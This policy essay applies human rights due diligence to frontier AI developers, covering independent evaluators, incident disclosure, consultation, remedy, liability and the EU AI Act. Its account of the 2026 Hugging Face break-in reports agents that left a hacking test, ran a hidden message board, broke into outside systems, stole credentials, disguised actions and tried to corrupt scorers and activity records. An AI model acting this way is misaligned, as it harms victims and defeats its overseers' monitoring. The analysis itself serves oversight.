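Governments that take the danger more seriously have not called for a halt either. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa, called for mandatory tests before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new institution to set and verify standards. They did not openly propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the countries that did not sign.

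With so little government support, a worldwide moratorium seems unlikely soon, so each developer will have to decide for itself when to stop. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the right principle, but outsiders cannot check what a company believes. If the company published a list of the test results or failed safeguards that would make it stop, they could check whether it followed that list.

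## Independent checks and disclosure of incidents

Outsiders need to know a developer's test results and what has gone wrong to check whether it follows its own rules for when to stop. Nearly all of that information comes from inside the company. Due diligence requires the company to track how well its safeguards work, because they can fail unnoticed. It also requires the company to report the results so that the people at risk can judge whether it is doing enough.

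### Why a company's own findings are weak evidence

A developer benefits from a good safety result whether or not its model is safe. Its report of one may well be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the same finding from someone with nothing to gain.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new safeguard works. A sound test passes a working safeguard 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. If the safeguard passes, the chance that it works rises to

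0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

Now suppose the company can rerun the test, adjust it and publish the most flattering version, so that a faulty safeguard passes 80% of the time. The same announcement then raises the chance only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Even an honest team that hopes to release a model on Friday will look for mistakes in a bad test result and accept a good one.

A company's admissions of failure are more believable than its favorable claims about itself, since it has little reason to invent them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on information from OpenAI itself, that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But an admission covers only what the company looked for and chose to publish.

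### Choosing, paying and informing the evaluator

Developers choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) see developers' choice of evaluators as a threat to independence.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But it still depends on their goodwill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they investigated the Hugging Face break-in with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they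 knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have had to consider whether developers would invite outsiders again.

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for safety evaluations. One option would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for someone other than the developers to assign the evaluators, so that a company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

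The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably without the safeguards that can hide its abilities, and to the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Internal documents and monitoring records show how the model behaved when no outsider was watching. Conversations with staff are harder to replace than these records, because staff know what the evaluator has failed to ask about.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. If a company can suppress unfavourable conclusions, the favourable ones it allows to be published are little more credible than its own announcements. A reasonable compromise is to let the company remove dangerous or secret details but not conclusions, and to let the evaluator tell readers when something important is missing.

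The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 give evaluators rights to investigate and publish, but no power to block a release. An evaluator that the company had chosen, and could drop, would find it very hard to use such a power, and a small non-profit is not accountable to the public for what it forbids. A more modest rule would require the company to wait for the evaluator's findings, and its board to answer each serious one in writing, before the release. The board could still decide badly, but its written answers would show that it knew about the findings.

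### Short tests, audits and government institutes

**Short tests before release** are the most familiar kind of check. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and a recent example is METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026. Such tests are fairly cheap and make models easier to compare, but they cover only what the company plans to sell. About two weeks later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so tests before release would not have covered it.

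An audit checks whether the evidence supports a company's own claims. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, about the danger from automated research. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. Outside review is useful here because the company has to correct its argument in public. However, an auditor who checks the claims a company makes may not notice the ones it left out. AI risk also has no equivalent yet of the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors rely on.

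**Government institutes** do not need the developers' money, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no company should have. By August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had published a report on agents that misbehaved during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised ways of sending each other messages. But an institute usually needs the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model, and its government must want to know the results. In April, the newsletter Transformer called government evaluations broken in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

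### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can investigate anything that looks odd. Amodei promised such evaluators in his September essay, and Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

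Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Starting with narrow access is understandable while the two organizations learn to work together, but Anthropic should not be able to suppress findings about biological threats.

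OpenAI followed on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, tests and internal use among the areas it will examine.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate assessment of its monitors.
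- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is far more access than outsiders had before. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend a combined total of about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. But assessors still have less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards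 for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which staff they meet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a milder view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praises the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

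The publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. However, it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and a careful reader would probably draw conclusions from several such refusals.

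### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in happened during a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some of its agents' safeguards for the test to measure the agents' full ability. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
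| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test. They advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
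| 19 July | OpenAI receives new alerts about its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. It probably could not have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even so, many companies would have spent a week consulting their lawyers before disclosing the incident.

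OpenAI's conduct before 19 July is much harder to defend. The staff who followed up the June alert worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI then restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service. It had closed the route the agents had used, but they found another within about a day.

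In OpenAI's defence, agents in a hacking test are bound to set off security alarms, so staff could easily mistake a real incident for normal test activity. A company that runs such tests can avoid this by deciding beforehand what the agents may access and stopping the test if they access anything else. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible, though no one outside the company has confirmed it.

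The outside investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's investigators had originally thought the agents were trying to get the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that the agents had disguised, though only in small experiments.

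These agents were working on ways to corrupt scorers and activity records, which is more worrying than theft of the answers. A developer can hide an answer sheet, but it depends on the scorers and records to find out what its models are doing.

The investigators disclosed serious limits to their work. The investigation covered seven agreed questions and mostly a single week. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's response, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators report that, apart from the redactions they marked,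 it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but no evidence either way on whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly, for which the public still depends on OpenAI or the courts.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training, restricted internet access from its research systems, and extended automatic monitoring to training and testing. It also began writing a procedure for misaligned behaviour, to settle who may stop an experiment and who coordinates the warning to affected parties. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, detection had improved greatly since July, but OpenAI still took longer to stop the run than its own rules allow, which is about an hour from the first concern to a pause.

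### The Medicare portal and other incidents

OpenAI was slower to warn the Australian government. It learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September. The delay was therefore between 10 and 40 days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint dates access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June. If the portal was one of those sites, more than two months passed before its operators could respond.

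A company may need time to establish what its agents saw, but it can send a warning before it knows everything. A three-sentence message would have let the operators close the gap, preserve their records and decide whether anyone was in danger. OpenAI had shown in July that it could inform a victim within a day. A government department that has not noticed an intrusion needs a prompt warning even more than a company that has already announced one.

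The public may know about only a minority of such incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. According to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all of them. No court has tested these claims, and many of the 80 may have been trivial. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had been open about misaligned behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

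OpenAI has a point about its rivals. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared assessment makes it easier for companies to be honest, because none has to disclose bad news alone. But this one covered four weeks chosen in advance, so it cannot replace prompt announcements by Google or Meta of incidents at other times.

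METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A log would help most if every company used the same definition of an incident, because otherwise a company that reported more honestly would look more dangerous than the others.

### What to publish and what to hold back

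Some details of an incident should stay secret. If a model explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, publishing the transcript would give the explanation to everyone. Publishing a description of a software flaw is similarly dangerous, but usually only until someone repairs the flaw. OpenAI's agents exploited one such flaw. OpenAI reported it to the software's maker on 6 July, worked with the company on repairs and described the attack publicly in late August. Security researchers have for years reported flaws to the maker before describing them publicly.

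Controlled disclosure extends the practice to other hazards by giving each audience the information it needs. The victim should immediately get the technical details it needs to protect itself. Evaluators and the responsible authorities should see nearly everything, under strict security. The public should learn what happened, when the company knew, who was affected, how bad it was and what has changed, since none of these facts helps anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for admitting METR. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who share reasoned conclusions.

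Companies can claim that information is too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing. They may also withhold information to protect trade secrets, which is a weaker reason than protecting the public. OpenAI, for example, limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. Reuters reports that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. Somebody outside the company should therefore see every redaction and confirm the reason for it. METR already opens its reports with a one-sentence statement on whether the company removed anything important.

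### Employees who report risks

Employees often know about a danger before any evaluator does, as when the team at OpenAI noticed the forbidden internet access in May. Developers have internal channels for reporting concerns, but these are of little use if the reports go to the same managers who ignored the warning.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks dangerous material. But Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If that is true, the evaluators who arrived the following month will learn less from them, whatever the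 reason for the dismissals.

Under the terms of OpenAI's new programme, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this does little to help an engineer who wants to report her own manager, because the request would identify her.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A company could also name in advance the people who may receive confidential safety information, such as a board committee, the embedded evaluators and the relevant authorities. Sharing such information with them would never count as a leak, though posting a working attack online still would. If the company wanted to dismiss an employee soon after they made such a report, someone outside management should first examine the reasons.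 Contractors need the same protection, because they may see a model's worst behaviour and are usually easier to dismiss.

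## Consulting affected people and providing remedy

Outside evaluators who report how dangerous a model is cannot accept that danger on other people's behalf. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should consult the people it may harm, which for extinction risks means everyone. It should also remedy any harm it causes or contributes to.

### Whether imposing a risk wrongs people

A developer that exposes people to a chance of extinction without their agreement arguably wrongs them even if nothing happens, for two reasons. The first is that it has no right to gamble with their lives. Suppose a man points a gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, knowing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is loaded. Most people would say he wronged her even if the gun was empty and she never found out. The second, from the philosopher John Oberdiek, is that imposing a risk takes away people's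 safe options. Someone who hides traps in a field removes safe ways across it, even if a walker happens to miss every trap.

The usual objection to requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk is that it would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive. The size of the risk alone doesn't distinguish driving from a small chance of extinction. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or 1 in 7,000 of the world's population, which is more than the expected deaths from a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction.

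Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, has proposed that people may impose a risk on someone if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most driving is acceptable under this test because the pedestrian also takes buses and receives deliveries, drivers need licences and insurance, and voters can demand lower speed limits. A drunk driver breaks the rules of that system, so he wrongs the pedestrian even if he doesn't hit her.

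Frontier AI only partly passes this test. Many people can use a chatbot for free, and everybody may gain from new medicines. But Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five civil society coalitions after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, points out that 2.2 billion people are still offline, so they share the risk but get little of the benefit. A country can also change its traffic rules if too many people die on its roads, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

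Like a driver, a developer does not need the consent of every individual it puts at risk, since that would give each of 8.2 billion people a veto. But drivers have public permission under rules that other people made, and a developer should have similar permission before it imposes a far less familiar risk.

### Whom to ask when everyone is at risk

A developer could begin with a panel chosen by lottery to reflect the world's population. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change recruited 100 people this way. If 100 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four. The members would need interpreters, payment, and briefings from experts who disagree with one another. If the developer wrote the briefings alone, it could largely determine the panel's conclusions.

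Elected governments have authority that no panel has, and they can make their decisions binding, but they answer only to their own voters. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and its government cannot consent on behalf of people in Malawi. Many other people live under governments they cannot vote out. A developer can at least ask foreign governments what they would require, starting with the 22 whose leaders called in September 2026 for mandatory tests.

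Civil society groups often know about harms that companies and governments have missed. But they are unelected, and the groups that can afford to attend a meeting in Geneva may not represent those that can't. The coalitions' report says that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented at the Global Dialogue, and it asks for help with visas and for online and regional consultations. IHRB wants permanent structures instead of one-off consultations. Permanent members could check whether a company had kept the promises it made to them the year before.

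People who are not yet born can be consulted only through someone who speaks for them. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to speak as if they were living in 2060. These residents were more willing to take on difficult long-term problems than those who spoke for themselves. A developer could give a few members of its panel the same task. These members would have to guess what future people want, which might include both protection from AI and the medicines it could produce.

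A panel is probably the best place to start, because a developer can set one up without anyone's permission. Before the panel meets, the developer should say which decision the panel can influence. If the developer rejects the panel's advice, it should publish its reasons.

### What developers have asked the public

Several developers have tried consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on other people's suggestions. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained an experimental model on them. The model was as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed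 less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views on AI. In 2025 it had more than 1,000 people from several countries judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with its rules for model behaviour. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected or postponed others.

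Meta and Stanford University ran a longer exercise in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants answered questions about chatbots, discussed the questions in small groups with information from experts, and then answered them again. This method shows what people think once they have considered the arguments. Meta promised to take the results into account, but it is hard to trace any particular decision to them.

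These trials show that a frontier developer can easily afford to consult 1,000 people, but they had modest effects and were mostly about how a chatbot should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project came closer to the subject of catastrophe in June 2023, when it and OpenAI asked 1,000 Americans to rank the risks of AI. Participants ranked overreliance on technology that people do not understand near the top. But a ranking of risks does not establish how much risk is acceptable, and none of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should train a more dangerous model.

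Opinion surveys are not much more help in showing how much risk people would accept. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* estimated how likely a disaster was, but nobody asked them what likelihood they would accept. A survey of Australians in August 2026 found that 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). However, someone who sees AI as a risk might still accept that risk, as most people do with cars.

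In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults a more relevant question, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. Respondents did not have to say what would count as proof or weigh the safety benefits of a delay against a later cure for cancer.

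A better survey would ask people to choose between concrete options. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction over the next ten years if AI probably cured most cancers in that time, or a 1 in a million chance if the cures arrived five years later. Most people find small probabilities hard to judge, so the survey should compare them with familiar risks and vary the wording to see whether the answers change. The results would not settle what is permissible, since a majority cannot waive a minority's right to life. But if 80% of people rejected a risk that a developer was already taking, the developer would have to justify taking the risk anyway.

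### Remedy and its limits

Someone seeking remedy under the Guiding Principles can go to court, to a public body such as an ombudsman, or to the company's own complaints procedure, which must not stop people from going to court. To be effective, the company's procedure should also be:

- trusted by the people it is meant for, and easy for them to find and use
- predictable, with known steps and time limits
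- fair to people who have less money and information than the company
- open about its progress and results, and consistent with human rights
- a source of lessons for the company, and designed with the people who may use it.

None of this is possible after extinction, so a developer has to rely on prevention alone. A company normally has a financial reason to be careful because it expects to be sued after an accident, but nobody would be left to sue after extinction. Even for lesser harms from AI, the civil society coalitions consider accountability afterwards insufficient.

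Remedy can still help the victims of smaller disasters. It can also make extinction less likely if a company that has to remedy a minor loss of control learns how to prevent a major one.

### What the victims of 2026 received

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to provide complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The company did not ask for money. Both requests were sensible. The records would help other companies recognise a similar attack, and Hugging Face had learned that defenders need suitable tools. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open Chinese model.

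OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote, although Delangue said the talks were good. He also ruled out a lawsuit. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), reports that he said a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish to fight the largest developers in court. A clinic or a village school would be even less able to afford a lawsuit.

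In September OpenAI set up a $1 billion programme to help defend essential services against cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), it offers AI tools, training and technical help, starting in the United States. The programme could prevent a good deal of harm, but it is less convincing as a remedy because OpenAI chose the recipients and much of the aid is its own products.

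Australia received something closer to remedy. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney for the June intrusions into government websites and the late warning about them. He said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, and he supported compulsory reporting of such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The apology was specific about what OpenAI had done wrong, and members of parliament could question Kwon about it, though Sam Altman declined to appear.

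OpenAI also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company to propose better rules for reporting incidents by the end of the year. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, adds that Australian governments and businesses would get credits from the $1 billion programme. Outside advice is a reasonable guarantee against repetition if OpenAI follows it. Credits are poor compensation for an agency that had to pay its own staff to investigate, because it can spend them only on products from the company that broke in. OpenAI should offer to reimburse the cost of the investigation in cash.

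Victims also need accurate information. In its first email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the model had stolen login credentials. If Stanciuc is right, the email understated the agency's need to change its passwords. It also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Developers and governments could avoid such delays by exchanging emergency contacts before the next incident.

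Searching for victims is part of providing remedy, because people who don't know that an agent has harmed them cannot complain. Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Finding every victim is expensive, however. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents.

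In September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking a ban on further unauthorised access but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". California filed its own suit in November, seeking court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, less than OpenAI spends on its search in a day. A judge might count far more violations, but the court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

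### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Compensation works only if the company can pay it. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it considered only its financial interest, it would not spend $1 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $5 billion in expected damage.

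Compulsory insurance reduces this gap. If the developer had to insure itself for $2 trillion, the insurer would charge more for a dangerous model and could insist on inspections. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, was due to propose in a talk that insurance requirements rise with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). This is a good principle because it spares companies with harmless products. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any for AI disasters. A single event could also hit thousands of their customers at once. Insurers might therefore refuse to sell the largest policies, which would effectively ban the models that need them.

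The nuclear industry offers a model for sharing larger losses. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a common fund, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the Act limits the industry's liability to that amount. The Japanese government expects the Fukushima disaster to cost more than ten times that.

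*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) draws lessons for AI from the nuclear liability system. A fund can pay victims quickly, and the promise of a liability cap can persuade companies to accept strict safety standards. Nuclear operators also remain liable when their poor security lets somebody else cause harm, a rule that would suit cases where model weights are stolen. But the paper acknowledges that a liability cap does not limit the damage itself.

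If ten frontier developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion to a fund after a disaster, the fund could pay victims up to $200 billion, and each developer would have a reason to worry about the other nine's conduct. To keep careful companies from subsidising careless ones, the fund could recover as much of its money as the company at fault could pay. Capping that company's liability would be unwise because it would restore part of the incentive to take dangerous risks.

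### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Neither insurance nor a fund can pay out after extinction, and for some smaller catastrophes the money would run out. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He would charge developers for it earlier. When an AI system causes a lesser harm that could have been catastrophic, the court would award normal compensation plus punitive damages for the larger risk the company had taken. In simplified form:

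punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of lesser harm

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans to release an agent that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident with $100 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $100 million. For simplicity, the example assumes that the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, which would then pay none of that cost. Since the accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, a court must charge the developer 100 times the expected cost of the catastrophe, or $10 billion, when the accident does happen.

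| | Chance of accident | Chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages after an accident | Developer's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $101 million |
| Safeguard that halves both risks | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 | $10 billion | $50.5 million |
| Safeguard that halves only the accident risk | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | $20 billion | $100.5 million |

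If the safeguard that halves both risks costs $40 million, the developer should buy it, because it cuts the developer's expected bill by $50.5 million. With normal compensation alone, the expected bill without the safeguard would be only $1 million, and the safeguard would save $500,000.

The last row shows how a developer could cheat by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before. In a reply under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that liability could encourage this. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the particular harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk. In the example, the court doubles the damages because the accident risk has halved and the catastrophic risk has not, so the developer gains almost nothing by preventing only the accidents that would have served as a warning.

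Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting near houses or keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a developer should have done differently, which is hard for outsiders to do.

The most serious objection is that the court needs a probability nobody knows. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in a million, the damages are $10 billion or $1 billion. For extinction, the sums become unmanageable. Even a 1 in a million chance of killing 8.2 billion people has an expected cost of $82 billion at the same value per life, and charging it to an accident that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening would mean damages of $8.2 trillion. If lesser harms were frequent, the court could spread the cost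 over them, which would add $82 million to each of 1,000 expected incidents. But the first sign of an uncontrollable system might be the catastrophe itself, in which case the developer would never pay.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. California, where several leading developers are based, does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule or accept that a bankrupt developer will not pay.

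The AI governance researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI. One advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to know in advance which safeguard works best. But putting a price on risk lets a rich company pay and carry on, and people who never accepted a chance of extinction have reason to object. Liability seems better used to make companies more careful within publicly set limits than to replace those limits.

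The proposal also depends on somebody suing. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of lesser harm Weil has in mind, but its victim declined to sue. A public authority could bring such cases instead, and most of the punitive damages could go into a compensation fund, since they are for a risk that everybody bore.

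## What the law requires and what remains voluntary

Laws in the European Union and three American states now require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish information about their safeguards and report serious incidents, which is part of what the UN Guiding Principles call for. None of these laws sets a maximum acceptable risk of extinction or requires developers to consult the people they put at risk. Courts might fill some of these gaps by applying older rules about the care that companies owe to others. Dutch judges have already used such rules to apply human rights standards to an oil company.

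### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that rely on the model.

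Human extinction clearly fits the EU's definition of systemic risk, but so might a hiring model that leads thousands of employers to reject disabled applicants. This makes the EU's approach closer to human rights due diligence than laws that start from a number of deaths. But developers cannot tell from the definition how many people must be harmed before a risk counts as systemic.

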